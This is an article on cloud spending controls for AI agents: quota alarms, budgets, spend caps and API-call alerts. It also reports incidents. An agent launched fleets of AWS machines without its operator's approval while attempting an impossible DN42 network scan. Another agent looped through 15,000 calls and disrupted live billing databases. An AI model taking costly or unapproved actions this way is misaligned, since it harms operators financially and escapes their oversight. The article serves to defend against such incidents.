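| 8 hours | $2,400 | A billing alert arrives after a fairly prompt update, and someone acts at once |
| 24 hours | $7,200 | The billing data take a full day |

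A quota alarm can lose much of its advantage if the operator is asleep when it arrives. If the operator reads the alarm eight hours late, the fleet costs a little over $2,400, about the same as if a billing alert had arrived after eight hours and the operator had responded immediately. If the operator also reads the billing alert eight hours late, the cost rises to $4,800.

The table also leaves out the time the fleet's cost takes to cross the budget threshold, which can be long with a monthly budget. Suppose an account normally spends $200 a day and has a $10,000 monthly budget with an alert at 80%. If the agent starts the fleet after two days, the account has spent $400 and takes about 25 hours to reach $8,000. With a reporting delay of 8 to 24 hours, the fleet runs for 33 to 49 hours and costs roughly $10,000 to $15,000 before anyone gets an alert. If the agent starts the fleet after 25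 days, the account has already spent $5,000 and reaches the threshold in about 10 hours.

A daily budget avoids most of this wait. The same fleet would cross a $300 daily threshold within an hour at any time of the month, which leaves only the reporting delay.

### Why an alert may come once or not at all

AWS sends an alert on actual cost only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold. Suppose the account in the example has a busy but legitimate month and reaches $8,000 on the 20th. The operator reads the alert and finds nothing wrong. If an agent starts a runaway fleet on the 22nd, that alert won't go out again until the next month. Further thresholds at 100%, 120% and 150% would help, but a daily budget would again do better, since its alert resets every day.

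AWS also offers alerts on forecast cost, which fire when forecast spending for the period exceeds the threshold. These can fire more than once if the forecast drops below the threshold and then rises above it again. A forecast alert can avoid the 25-hour wait in the earlier example, because it can fire before the account has spent $8,000. But the forecast can't include a new fleet until the fleet's cost reaches the billing data, so the reporting delay remains.

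AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to make a forecast, and forecast alerts don't fire until then. This is a particular problem for operators who follow the usual advice and give the agent its own new account. For the first five weeks, when the agent's permissions and instructions have been tested least, the only alerts that work are those based on actual cost.

### Budgets that take action

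AWS Budgets can restrict provisioning as well as send alerts. In one of AWS's examples, when spending reaches 80% of the budget, a policy automatically denies the user permission to provision more resources. Other budget actions stop machines, but as with any automatic shutdown, the stopped machines may be replaced. Both kinds of action rely on billing data, which arrives late, so at $300 an hour, spending may pass the threshold by thousands of dollars before they take effect.

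Budget Controls for AWS, the open-source package that acts at 90% of a budget, has another weakness against runaway agents. The package reads a tag on each resource to decide whether to report it, stop it or terminate it. If a machine lacks this tag, the package adds it with the value Inform and only reports the machine, according to AWS. The machines an agent creates by mistake will mostly be new and untagged, so the package would email the operator a list of them and leave them running. The operator can fix this by requiring the agent to launch every machine with the tag set to Stop. The package also acts at most once a month unless someone raises the budget, so it wouldn't respond to a second runaway in the same month.

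*Cost Alerting & Budgets* (2026), part of an online course, ranks spending controls by delay. A budget in the agent's own code acts instantly, a provider's cap takes minutes, a cloud budget alert takes hours, and a billing export takes a day. In the course's demonstration, a loop with a 50-cent ceiling stops after fewer than ten calls.

This works well for calls to a language model, because the program can calculate the price of each call as soon as it finishes, but less well for machines, whose cost depends on how long they run. A program that has just launched a $30-an-hour machine has spent almost nothing, and if the program crashes, it stops tracking the cost while the machine keeps running.

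### Google Cloud's spend caps

Google first introduced monthly spending caps for a single product. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced them for the Gemini API, which gives programs access to Google's AI models. Google Cloud then tried a broader version in a private preview. This version warned customers when a project reached its limit and then paused API traffic, according to heise online's *Google Cloud hits the brakes on AI costs*.

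Google Cloud's spend caps entered public preview on July 28, 2026. In the announcement, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, Nambi (2026) promised that caps for AI services would act "within minutes" of spending reaching the threshold. According to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026), the feature became generally available in November, and customers can now also manage caps through an API.

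A cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month. As of November 2026, Google Cloud offers caps for four services:

- Gemini API
- Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, for building and running AI models and agents
- Cloud Run, which runs packaged programs without the customer managing a server
- Cloud Run functions, which runs short programs on demand

In *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps*, cloud engineer Aleinikov (2026) counts six products that customers can cap, because he lists two products from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, separately. Firebase lists four. Compute Engine isn't on any of these lists. Aleinikov also warns that the caps don't stop BigQuery (data analysis), Cloud SQL, outgoing network traffic or the machines behind GKE, Google's service for running large groups of packaged programs.

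The $300-an-hour fleet could therefore run all month on Compute Engine without triggering a cap. If an agent uses Gemini through the same project in which it creates virtual machines, Google Cloud blocks further calls to the model when the agent's Gemini spending reaches the cap. The agent then stops working, but its machines keep running with no agent to delete them.

### How a Google cap works

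Google Cloud can act quickly because it estimates spending from list prices, ignoring discounts and credits, instead of waiting for the final cost. A customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would therefore reach the cap after about $800 of real charges. Google Cloud emails billing administrators and project owners at 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap, and customers can't change those percentages or recipients.

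Google Cloud makes fast estimates only for "certain services", which it doesn't name in its instructions. For other services, it compares the cap with actual costs, which have the usual delay. Nambi's promise of a response within minutes covers AI services, so a cap on Cloud Run may be slower.

Once spending passes the cap, Google Cloud pauses new usage of the service. It lets requests already in progress finish, deletes nothing and keeps charging for resources that exist continuously, such as storage. Customers also pay for anything they use between reaching the cap and the pause taking effect. Google Cloud recommends setting the cap slightly below the real spending limit, and Aleinikov suggests 80 to 90% of that limit.

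That margin is enough only if the delay is short. At $300 an hour, a five-minute delay costs $25, which fits easily within the margin on a $1,000 limit. An eight-hour delay costs $2,400, so spending would pass the limit even if the cap were set at $1.

A cap can also stop protecting the project while the agent is still active. At the start of each month, Google Cloud lifts every cap it has enforced and resets the spending total to zero. If nobody has fixed an agent that hit a $1,000 cap on the 20th, it can spend another $1,000 from the 1st. If someone lifts the cap by hand to get a service working again, the cap stays off for the rest of the month unless someone raises its amount, so the project is unprotected just after an incident. Moving a project to another billing account deletes its caps.

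Lifting a cap requires a specific permission, which an operator should keep from the agent, like the permission to request more quota.

The July announcement also introduced early anomaly alerts for the same four services. Google Cloud estimates each project's normal daily spending, checks early cost signals against it, and lists the three items that contributed most to an increase. These alerts should give earlier notice than ordinary anomaly detection, but like the caps, they don't cover Compute Engine.

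### AWS's spend limits

AWS announced its version, called spend limits, on September 16, 2026. Spend limits do cover virtual machines. When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses the project and stops all its resources. The main drawback is that AWS is still releasing the feature to a limited number of customers. Those customers need a paid plan and can set limits on up to 10 projects.

The lowest limit a customer can set is $20 or AWS's conservative estimate of the project's likely spending that month, whichever is greater. AWS bases this estimate on spending so far, the resources now running and the previous month's activity. An operator who wants to set a $100 limit during a runaway will have to stop the fleet first. The minimum may still be high the following month, because the estimate will then include the month of the incident. It is better to set the limit before giving an agent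 any credentials.

AWS notifies the customer when actual costs reach 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit, or when the project is on track to reach it within 10 days. Customers can also turn on three early controls:

| Control | Acts before the projected limit date by | What AWS does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop new resource creation | About 7 days | Blocks new launches with a service control policy |
| Pause idle resources | About 5 days | Pauses idle EC2 machines, databases and SageMaker endpoints, which serve AI models |
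| Pause top cost drivers | About 4 days | Pauses the most expensive active resources in EC2, RDS (databases), Lambda, Bedrock (AI models) and SageMaker |

These controls suit a slow overrun. Suppose a project has $200 left and an agent's extra machines bring its spending to $20 a day. At that rate, the project would reach its limit in 10 days, so AWS sends a notification almost immediately, blocks new launches after about three days, and pauses the most expensive resources after about six.

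A fast runaway does not leave enough time for these stages. At $300 an hour, a project with $1,000 left reaches its limit in 3 hours and 20 minutes, so all the early controls would be due at once, whenever AWS first records the fleet's cost.

Changes to a spend limit take effect immediately, but AWS doesn't state how long it takes to detect new spending. AWS describes spend limits as a type of AWS Budgets, so they may use the same data and have the same delay of many hours. With an eight-hour delay, the fleet would cost $2,400, which is $1,400 more than the project had left.

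It isn't entirely clear who would pay for the excess. AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay for a project in a month. But to reactivate a paused project, the customer has to set a new limit that covers spending to date plus "any usage that was not charged". This suggests that AWS holds back charges above the limit and may collect them if the customer reactivates the project. Google Cloud says it bills customers for such overruns.

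### What AWS stops, terminates or deletes

The control for idle resources would probably miss a runaway fleet. AWS treats an ordinary EC2 machine as idle if its peak processor use stayed below 5% and its network traffic below 5 MB a day over the past 14 days. Machines that an agent launched yesterday don't have 14 days of history, even if they have done nothing since.

The control for top cost drivers is much more likely to catch the fleet, but "pause" can mean something drastic:

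- AWS terminates EC2 machines. It first saves a copy of each attached disk, called a snapshot, and it also gives up their reserved addresses. Data in memory and on temporary disks would be lost.
- It stops RDS databases, which restart automatically after seven days. AWS stops them again if the limit is still at risk.
- It disconnects Lambda functions from the events that trigger them, without deleting any code.
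- It deletes capacity that the customer has reserved for AI models in Bedrock. If the model is one the customer has fine-tuned, AWS deletes the trained model too, and the customer has to train it again.

AWS chooses these resources by cost, so it could terminate an expensive production server before an agent's many small machines. An operator who wants this control should give the agent its own project.

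Blocking new launches is milder, though AWS warns that autoscaling may be unable to add machines while the block is on. This is surprising, because service control policies don't restrict the service-linked role that Auto Scaling normally uses. A customer who depends on autoscaling should test this before turning the block on.

When a project reaches its spending limit, AWS keeps its data and reactivates the project once the owner raises the limit, though some resources may need a manual restart. If the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the data, so a small team that rarely checks an old project could lose everything in it.

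The table compares these tools with a quota alarm for the purpose of catching runaway virtual machines:

| Tool | Delay | Covers virtual machines? | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quota alarm | Usually minutes | Yes, with gaps | Notify someone or start a program |
| AWS Budgets | Usually 8 to 12 hours between updates, sometimes a day | Yes | Notify someone, block launches or stop machines |
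| Google Cloud budget | Usually up to a day, sometimes longer | Yes | Notify someone or start a program |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Minutes for AI services | No | Pause one service in one project |
| AWS spend limit | AWS gives no figure | Yes | Pause the whole project |

### The argument for hard caps by default

In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) argues that every service with usage-based prices should cut customers off at a spending cap unless they remove it. Coding agents make it much easier to create things that cost money, and people with little experience now do so. Willison considers an email alert insufficient because a customer may receive it at midnight and wake up to thousands of dollars in further charges.

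Willison expects most businesses and individuals to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, though the usual objection to spending caps is that businesses don't want their applications to fail because of a budget. Anyone who would rather risk the bill could tick a clearly worded box accepting responsibility for the charges.

The case is strong for personal projects and experiments, where an outage does little harm and the owner may be unable to afford the bill. It is weaker for a large online store, where any automatic shutdown is risky. Willison's opt-out would handle this as long as the store's staff saw the box before the cap took effect. AWS seems to make a similar distinction. It designed spend limits mainly for learning, experiments and test environments, and recommends them for production only where a brief pause is acceptable.

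Caps would still lag behind spending if they were the default. With billing data eight hours old, a hard cap would let the $300-an-hour fleet run up $2,400 in charges, unless the provider absorbed the difference. Even OpenAI, which sells access to its models by the request, warns that spending can slightly exceed its hard limits because enforcement isn't instantaneous. For virtual machines, a low default quota complements a cap well because it slows spending until the cap takes effect.

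### The July 2026 billing fault

Hard caps also depend on the provider calculating costs correctly. On July 16, 2026, AWS began showing customers inflated cost estimates. The Next Web's *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* reported figures of up to $2.5 trillion, and The Stack (2026) reported some above $1 quadrillion. One customer got a half-billion-dollar forecast for two storage areas holding a few megabytes.

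The fault was in the pricing step, where AWS uses conversion data to match its usage units to its pricing units. A configuration change caused updates to this data to fail, which inflated the charges AWS calculated. AWS's internal alarms detected the problem eight minutes after it began, but they did not stop the calculations or alert an engineer. AWS learned of it from customers more than four hours later.

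The inflated estimates set off false budget and anomaly alerts. AWS's account, as quoted by The Stack, doesn't mention budget actions, so it is unclear whether any actions stopped machines or blocked launches. It seems likely that some did, because budget actions start when spending crosses a threshold, and Budget Controls for AWS starts its shutdown when it receives the same kind of notification that AWS was sending in error.

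People also acted on the false figures. One customer reported panicking and destroying everything in the account. Estimates that rose sharply but remained believable were probably more dangerous than the absurd ones, because an operator running an agent might reasonably blame the agent.

The fault could also have hidden real runaway provisioning. AWS paused its estimates to keep them from growing, and they were still paused about four hours later, according to the status updates collected by IsDown's *Inaccurate Estimated Billing Data* (2026). A fleet that started during the pause would not have shown up in anyone's estimated costs. A separate cost-monitoring tool wouldn't have helped if it relied on AWS's cost reports. Cloudability's *AWS* (2026), a status notice from one such tool, warned customers that the tool's figures might be wrong too.

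AWS sends an actual-cost alert only once per period, so customers whose monthly alert went out in error on July 16 may have had no working alert at that threshold for the rest of July.

Quota alarms don't use prices, and AWS said the billing fault didn't affect actual usage, so the vCPU counts should have remained correct. An operator who received an alarmingly high cost estimate could have checked the number of running machines, and a normal count would have made a runaway fleet unlikely. In February, AWS had trouble publishing EC2 metrics but reported no billing fault. Keeping both signals is useful because they can fail separately.

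AWS says it has since changed its internal alarms to halt the calculations and notify engineers. The change matters more now than it did in July because AWS launched spend limits two months later. If a similar fault reached the data behind those limits, AWS could pause healthy projects or, where customers have turned on the control for top cost drivers, terminate their machines.

### Where billing alerts do better

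A single budget can cover everything a customer pays for. Google Cloud customers can set one for an entire billing account, a group of projects, a single service or all resources with a particular label. A company using AWS can track its other accounts from its management account. Even dozens of quota alarms couldn't match that coverage, because some services publish no quota metric. If an agent starts using a service that nobody thought to monitor, its charges still count toward the budget.

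Cost is also a better measure of the harm. A quota alarm counts 192 vCPUs of small web servers the same as the 192 vCPUs in one machine with eight of the latest GPUs, although the GPU machine costs many times as much. A quota alarm would also report a batch job that briefly doubles the vCPU count, even though the job may cost only a few dollars, too little to trigger a sensible budget alert.

A budget alert also catches small, lasting waste better than a quota alarm does. Suppose an agent leaves behind one machine that costs $3 an hour, and the account's quota alarm allows for that much variation. The alarm never fires, but the machine costs $2,160 over 30 days. A budget set a little above normal monthly spending would reveal it, and a 24-hour delay would add only $72, compared with $7,200 for the $300-an-hour fleet.

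## Costs that quota alarms miss, and alerts on individual API calls

Spending can rise while the number of vCPUs in use stays flat. An agent can replace a cheap machine with an expensive one that has the same number of vCPUs, or spend heavily on services that have no compute quota. Alerts on individual API calls catch some of this spending and identify the credentials behind each call.

### Equal vCPUs, unequal prices

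AWS's p5.48xlarge and p6-b300.48xlarge each have eight Nvidia GPUs, and each counts as 192 vCPUs toward the P quota. In mid-2026, the P5 had a list price of $55.04 an hour in Northern Virginia, according to DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge*, and the P6 cost $142.42, according to Holori's *AWS p6-b300.48xlarge Price*.

If an account normally runs one p5.48xlarge, and an agent stops it and launches a p6-b300.48xlarge instead, the account costs an extra $87 an hour, or about $2,100 a day. No threshold on P usage would catch the change, because usage is 192 vCPUs before and after. A total GPU count wouldn't catch it either, because both machines have eight. Google Cloud's separate counts for each GPU model would reveal such a swap.

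The gap is wider across classes. This table adds prices from CloudPrice's *p6 b200.48xlarge* and ec2db's *r7i.48xlarge*. All five machines have 192 vCPUs.

| Machine | GPU model | Quota class | Price per hour | Price per vCPU-hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r7i.48xlarge | None | Standard | $12.70 | 6.6 cents |
| g7e.48xlarge | RTX PRO Server 6000 | G | $33.14 | 17.3 cents |
| p5.48xlarge | H100 | P | $55.04 | 28.7 cents |
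| p5en.48xlarge | H200 | P | $63.30 | 33.0 cents |
| p6-b300.48xlarge | B300 | P | $142.42 | 74.2 cents |

Prices per vCPU differ even within a family. Twelve p5.4xlarge machines use 192 vCPUs, the same as one p5.48xlarge, but at DoiT's price of $6.88 an hour each, they cost $82.56 an hour, 50% more than the p5.48xlarge.

For an early warning based on cost, an operator can write a small program that lists the running machines every few minutes, adds up their list prices and publishes the total to CloudWatch as a custom metric. An alarm on that metric would catch the swap within minutes. The total would ignore discounts, but that hardly matters for an alarm meant to catch large jumps.

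### Costs outside compute quotas

That program would still miss everything except machines, including outgoing data. Suppose a cloud provider charges 9 cents a gigabyte for traffic to the internet, and an agent has one 2-vCPU machine sending data at a steady 1 gigabit per second. The machine sends 10,800 gigabytes a day, which costs $972, while the vCPU count rises by only 2.

Several of these costs have metrics of their own, though some are slow or awkward to use:

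| Cost | Metric that could trigger an alarm | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to AI models | Amazon Bedrock's counts of calls and tokens | Prices differ by model |
| Data transfer | Outgoing network traffic of each machine | Includes traffic that is free or cheap |
| Disks | Disk quota usage on Google Cloud, Trusted Advisor's checks on AWS | The AWS figures can be a day old |
| Files in Amazon S3 | Size of each storage bucket | AWS updates it once a day |
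| Load balancers | AWS's usage count | The quota it retrieves may be wrong |

(Bedrock is the AWS service that gives programs access to AI models. Tokens are the short pieces of text in which providers measure what a model reads and writes.)

The slow storage metrics do little harm because storage charges usually build up over weeks. Data transfer needs more care because an alarm on one machine's traffic won't cover machines an agent creates later. The operator needs a query that adds up the traffic of every machine in the region. An alarm on the number of load balancers avoids the problem of the wrong quota.

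Quota metrics do cover machines spread over many regions, but usage in each region can stay too low to trigger an alarm. Suppose an operator has set an alarm at 70 vCPUs in every AWS region, and an agent launches 64 vCPUs in each of eight regions that the account doesn't normally use. No alarm fires, but the account is now running 512 extra vCPUs, which cost about $34 an hour at the r7i's price per vCPU. The threshold in an unused region should be zero, although blocking the region is safer. On Google Cloud, one PromQL query can add up usage across all regions.

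### Two large bills for API calls

In two incidents from 2026, API calls seem to have accounted for most or all of the cost, so a compute quota alarm would probably not have triggered.

The first victim was a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. InfoQ reports that attackers took access keys from one of its EC2 machines and used them to call Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, which cost $14,000 in one day. The agency had experimented with a chatbot meant to use Haiku, the cheapest line of Claude models, and expected to pay less than $100. But the stolen keys gave full access to Bedrock, where AWS had enabled all models by default since 2025.

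Someone who steals a key to mine cryptocurrency has to create a fleet of machines, which a quota alarm can detect, but a thief with access to models can resell the calls without launching any machines. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a market for stolen model credentials and puts victims' losses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some cases passed $100,000 in one day.

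An alarm on Bedrock's token count would have suited the agency well, because the agency normally used almost no tokens. If the thieves spent evenly over the day, they cost the agency about $10 a minute, so disabling the keys within ten minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $100. Bedrock publishes its metrics separately for each region, so the agency would have needed an alarm in every region where the keys worked.

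The second case, which involved no attacker, comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consulting arm. It also supplied the headline of Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. A global financial-services company had an agent correcting anomalies in its accounting ledger. According to Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, the agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another in a loop, making more than 15,000 API calls and running up about $50,000 in charges in less than an hour. It also disrupted live business transactions, because it could write to the company's billing databases.

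That comes to about $3.30 a call, at 250 or more calls a minute. Churchill doesn't name the API. The price suggests requests to a large model with a lot of text in each, but that is a guess.

An alert on calls per minute could have caught the loop. Suppose the agent normally made no more than 20 calls a minute, and an alarm set at 50 fired three minutes after the loop began, when the agent had spent about $2,500. A program that immediately revoked the agent's access would have saved about $47,500 of the $50,000. A person who took half an hour to respond would have saved less than half of the total. A billing alert would have arrived hours after the loop ended.

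Churchill, who runs a fleet of agents, recommends a limit that the agent's software checks before every paid call. With a cap of 200 calls, this agent would have spent less than $700. Such a limit works better than any alarm when the agent is faulty, but it wouldn't have helped the agency, because a thief with a stolen key doesn't run the victim's software. Protecting against stolen keys requires controls on the provider's side, such as usage alarms, permissions limited to one model, or the spending caps that Google Cloud now offers for AI services.

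### How a provisioning-call alert works

A provisioning-call alert notifies someone when a log records an API call that creates a resource. AWS records these calls in CloudTrail. According to AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs*, each entry gives the identity that made the request, the service, the action and its parameters, and AWS's response. For a launch, the entry includes the machine type. Google Cloud and Azure keep similar logs.

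By default, CloudTrail logs management events, such as launching a machine, but not data events, such as reading a stored file (AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*).

To turn an entry into an alert, the operator creates a trail, which is a setting that saves the log, and then a rule in EventBridge. This rule matches launches of the largest common machine size:

```
{
  "source": ["aws.ec2"],
  "detail-type": ["AWS API Call via CloudTrail"],
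  "detail": {
    "eventSource": ["ec2.amazonaws.com"],
    "eventName": ["RunInstances"],
    "requestParameters": {
      "instanceType": [{"suffix": ".48xlarge"}]
    }
  }
}
```

The rule matches every launch request if the requestParameters block is left out. With the block, it may miss a launch that takes its machine type from a saved template, because the request may not state the type. Test launches with and without a template would show whether the rule catches both.

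By default, AWS applies such rules to calls that change something but not to read-only management calls. A model call doesn't create or change a resource, so an operator who wants an alert on InvokeModel, the Bedrock command for calling a model, should test whether a rule in its default state matches it. If it doesn't, the rule's state needs to be set to ENABLED_WITH_ALL_CLOUDTRAIL_MANAGEMENT_EVENTS.

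CloudTrail typically delivers its log files within about five minutes of a call on average, with no guarantee, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*. Some older pages still give 15 minutes. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured a week of deliveries to the accounts of Tracebit, a security company:

- The average delay was about two and a half minutes.
- 99% of entries arrived within slightly more than five minutes.
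- Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours.

Delays also depended on how busy a region was. In the busiest region of Tracebit's busiest account, the average delay was 2 minutes 44 seconds, while in the quietest nearly every entry took exactly five minutes. According to Cox, CloudTrail starts a five-minute timer when the first event arrives, collects any that follow, and writes the file when the timer runs out. In a quiet region the first event is often the only one, so it waits the full five minutes. If an agent launched machines in a region nobody uses, those launches would therefore be among the slowest events to appear in the log files.

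These figures are for files arriving in storage. EventBridge receives the same events by another route, so its delay may be different, and Cox didn't measure it. For launches, EC2 also notifies EventBridge directly when a machine enters the pending state and again when it is running (AWS). Each notification contains the machine's ID and state but not the caller, so a program has to look up the rest.

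### Provisioning-call alerts compared with quota alarms

Quota alarms and alerts on individual API calls are similarly fast on AWS. A quota alarm that needs only one high reading fires about two minutes after a machine starts running, and the log entry that triggers a call alert usually appears two to five minutes after the call. On Google Cloud and Azure, where quota data can be slower, a call alert may well come first. A call alert can also detect a launch that never crosses a usage threshold, such as a single GPU machine in an account that already runs many.

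The log is far better than the vCPU count for attribution. The count rises by 192 no matter who launched the machine, while the log entry records the role or key that made the request. The entry doesn't show who was using that credential, so in the agency's case the log would have listed the thieves' calls under the agency's own key. If five agents share one role, the operator may also struggle to tell which of them made a call, so each agent should have its own role.

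An alert rule that matches every launch sends a message for each one, including those from autoscaling and nightly jobs. In an account with 200 launches a day, people will soon stop reading the messages. Limiting the rule to large machines solves this but misses small ones. A quota alarm sends one message when total usage becomes unusual.

A rule that alerts on launch calls catches Spot machines and the instance classes missing from AWS's usage metrics, because they launch through the same API as other machines. It can also catch requests that AWS refused, since CloudTrail logs failed calls too. Like a CloudWatch alarm, the rule works in one region, though it can forward events to a central account.

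Alerts on provisioning calls are weakest at detecting a fleet that grows through many ordinary launches. Suppose an agent tests software by launching an 8-vCPU machine every ten minutes, running a test and deleting the machine. If the deletions start to fail, the account will be running 144 machines with 1,152 vCPUs after 24 hours. No rule about launches can detect this failure, because the caller, machine type and launch frequency are the same as before.

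A quota alarm at 70 vCPUs would fire after the ninth launch, about 80 minutes into the fault. Because the metric is a running total, the operator doesn't need to decide in advance which calls are suspicious, and the alarm works whether the growth comes from failed deletions, too many launches or two agents doing the same job.

A running total also gives the operator more than one chance to detect a launch. An alert on an individual API call depends on a single log entry, so the alert is late if the entry arrives 16 hours late, and never comes if a mistake in the rule keeps the entry from matching. EC2 publishes the vCPU count every minute while the machines run, so an operator who fixes a broken quota alarm in the afternoon will still learn about machines that were launched that morning and are still running.

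### Counting API calls

An operator can also count calls, which is a middle option between an alert on each call and an alarm on the total. AWS's CallCount metric records the number of calls to each command every minute. Warrier and Chang explain in *Monitor AWS control plane API usage metrics in Datadog* that it covers "control plane" commands, which create, change, delete or describe resources, and they include RunInstances among their examples.

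If an account normally makes ten launch requests an hour, its operator could set an alarm at 30. The count for any one minute might be only 0 or 1, so the alarm should use the hourly total. It would ignore routine launches but fire when an agent repeats a request in a tight loop, even if each machine is small. It could also fire when AWS refuses the launches because the quota is full, as long as the count includes refused requests. The operator can run a test to confirm that it does.

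The number of calls is still a poor measure of how many machines an agent launches. An agent could launch 500 machines with five requests, which wouldn't trigger an alarm set at 30 calls. The alarm would also miss the agent whose deletions failed, because its rate of launches never changed. And the metric doesn't identify the caller, so someone has to find that in the log.

A percentage of the rate limit is an even worse threshold because rate limits are high. Warrier and Chang give an example with ListKeys, a command in AWS's service for encryption keys. Calls normally peaked on weekdays, but they jumped on a Sunday and again over the next five days, always staying below the limit of 30,000 a minute. Anomaly detection picked up the change, which could have come from a faulty software update.

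CloudTrail has its own anomaly detection, called Insights. It logs an event when an account's use of management commands differs significantly from its usual pattern (AWS), and an EventBridge rule can turn that event into an alert. Customers have to enable Insights, and like CloudWatch's anomaly detection, it will probably work less well in a new account.

AWS also publishes ThrottleCount, the number of requests it rejected because they came too fast. An agent stuck in a retry loop could raise it quickly. In most accounts it should normally be near zero, so even a low threshold would cause few false alarms.

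For model calls, Bedrock's token counts are more useful than request counts, because the price of a request depends mostly on its length. The accounting agent's calls were unusual in both number and length, so an alert on either count might have worked.

### Should provisioning alerts come first?

InfoQ argues that teams should set alerts on RunInstances, InvokeModel and CreateStack (the command that applies a CloudFormation template) before they give an agent its first credential, because a call appears in the log within minutes but its cost doesn't appear on the bill until a day later. The article draws on advice from Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, who recommends blocking expensive machine families, alerting on launches of large machines, and keeping budgets and anomaly detection "as the safety net when everything else fails".

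The timing argument is sound, and budgets work best as a backstop. But the advice leaves out usage alarms, which are about as fast as alerts on calls. Schmidt says an agent that can only launch small machines "caps its own damage". That restriction limits the cost of each machine, but with a quota of 1,000 vCPUs the agent could still launch 500 machines with 2 vCPUs each, and none of them would trigger an alert for large machines. The quota limits the size of that fleet, and a quota alarm would flag it.

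Alerts on InvokeModel are also impractical for any program that uses models all day. The accounting agent would have generated more than 15,000 messages in an hour. The advice fits the agency better, because it was supposed to use only Haiku. An alert on calls to any other model would have fired only when the thieves used one. Denying access to the other models would have been even better, and InfoQ recommends that too.

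InfoQ concludes that existing controls would have reduced such incidents to "blocked API calls", but this is true only of deny policies that cover the right calls. An alert blocks nothing unless it triggers a program that does, and a single call gives that program very little information to act on. The launch of one large machine at 3 a.m. might come from a runaway agent or a scheduled training job. Total usage far above normal is a safer reason to block further launches automatically.

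An operator can reserve urgent alerts on individual API calls for things the agent should never do, such as launching a GPU machine, using a new region or calling an unapproved model. The operator can record ordinary launches in a searchable list. When a quota alarm fires, the list can be used to find which credential launched the machines, what types they are and when the growth began.

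## The DN42 incident of May 2026 tested against each alarm

The agent that ran up a $6,531.30 AWS bill for its operator did much of its work in public, on the forums of the network it set out to scan. The incident is unusually well documented as a result, except for what happened inside the AWS account. Testing each alarm against it therefore requires some assumptions as well as the record.

### What the record shows

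DN42 (Decentralized Network 42) is a private network where volunteers practice running the kind of routing systems that connect the networks that make up the internet. Lan Tian published the participants' chat logs and the agent's messages in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), four days after the agent first appeared.

On the morning of May 9, the agent opened a public request asking an administrator to register it so that it could "create an index of the network". It set a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire. Its instructions barred it from writing code in repositories without permission, so participants told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner.

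*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post that draws on Lan Tian's account, describes the next steps. The operator gave permission, and the agent proposed scanning a block of about 2^120 addresses every hour, at 100 gigabits a second. One participant estimated that scanning even a small subdivision of the block at that speed would take around a thousand years. The agent could never have finished the job, however many machines it added.

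The agent chose five m8g.12xlarge machines, plus load balancers and Lambda functions. According to InfoQ, it then reapplied its template repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole setup each time. It had asked before writing a registration file, which costs nothing, but it launched the machines without asking.

| Time (Pacific) | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 9, by 8:47 a.m. | The agent asks to join DN42 | Lan Tian |
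| May 9, after 1:08 p.m. | The agent files its scanning proposal | *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network*, with the earliest time from Lan Tian's chat log |
| About a day after the agent appeared | The operator sees the card charge and stops the agent | Lan Tian and InfoQ |
| May 10 | An email asks DN42 participants for donations toward the $6,531.30 | *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* |
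| Later | AWS reduces the bill to $1,894 | InfoQ |

The operator learned of the problem from card charges and wrote, after stopping the agent, "the cost too high and much charges on card". AWS normally bills once a month, so operators can't count on a card charge arriving after one day.

The operator seems to be the only source for the amount of the bill. The figure appeared in an email in which the operator asked for money, and the blogger, who drafted the post with AI help, did not verify it. One commenter couldn't tell whether the affair was real or performance art. The public accounts also leave out the launch times, the number of copies, the account's quota and any breakdown of the charges. Participants guessed that the machines were in Singapore, but the region is unconfirmed.

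### Why five machines don't explain the bill

An m8g.12xlarge has 48 vCPUs, so the five in one copy of the template use 240, all in the Standard class. The calculations here assume $2.15 an hour for each machine, roughly the list price in Northern Virginia. One copy costs $10.75 an hour, or $258 a day, and the bill was about 25 times that daily cost.

A more expensive region would not close the gap. Even at the 6.6 cents per vCPU-hour that AWS charges for the memory-heavy r7i, one copy would cost only about $380 a day. A longer run would not close the gap either. One copy would have cost about $420 over the roughly 39 hours between the first mention of the agent in the chat log and the end of May 10.

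Something else has to account for roughly $6,270:

| Possible cause | What it would take to add $6,270 |
| --- | --- |
| More copies of the machines | About 24 extra copies running for a full day |
| Outgoing traffic at 9 cents a gigabyte | About 70,000 gigabytes, which five machines could send in under three hours at half their rated speed |
| Load balancers and Lambda functions | Heavy traffic or a very large number of them, because each costs little when idle |

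There is evidence of extra copies, but no reliable count. The only figure comes from a participant who had no access to the account, refused to donate and complained about "rogue agents spinning up 30 aws servers". Thirty machines would be six copies and would cost about $1,550 a day, leaving some $5,000 unexplained.

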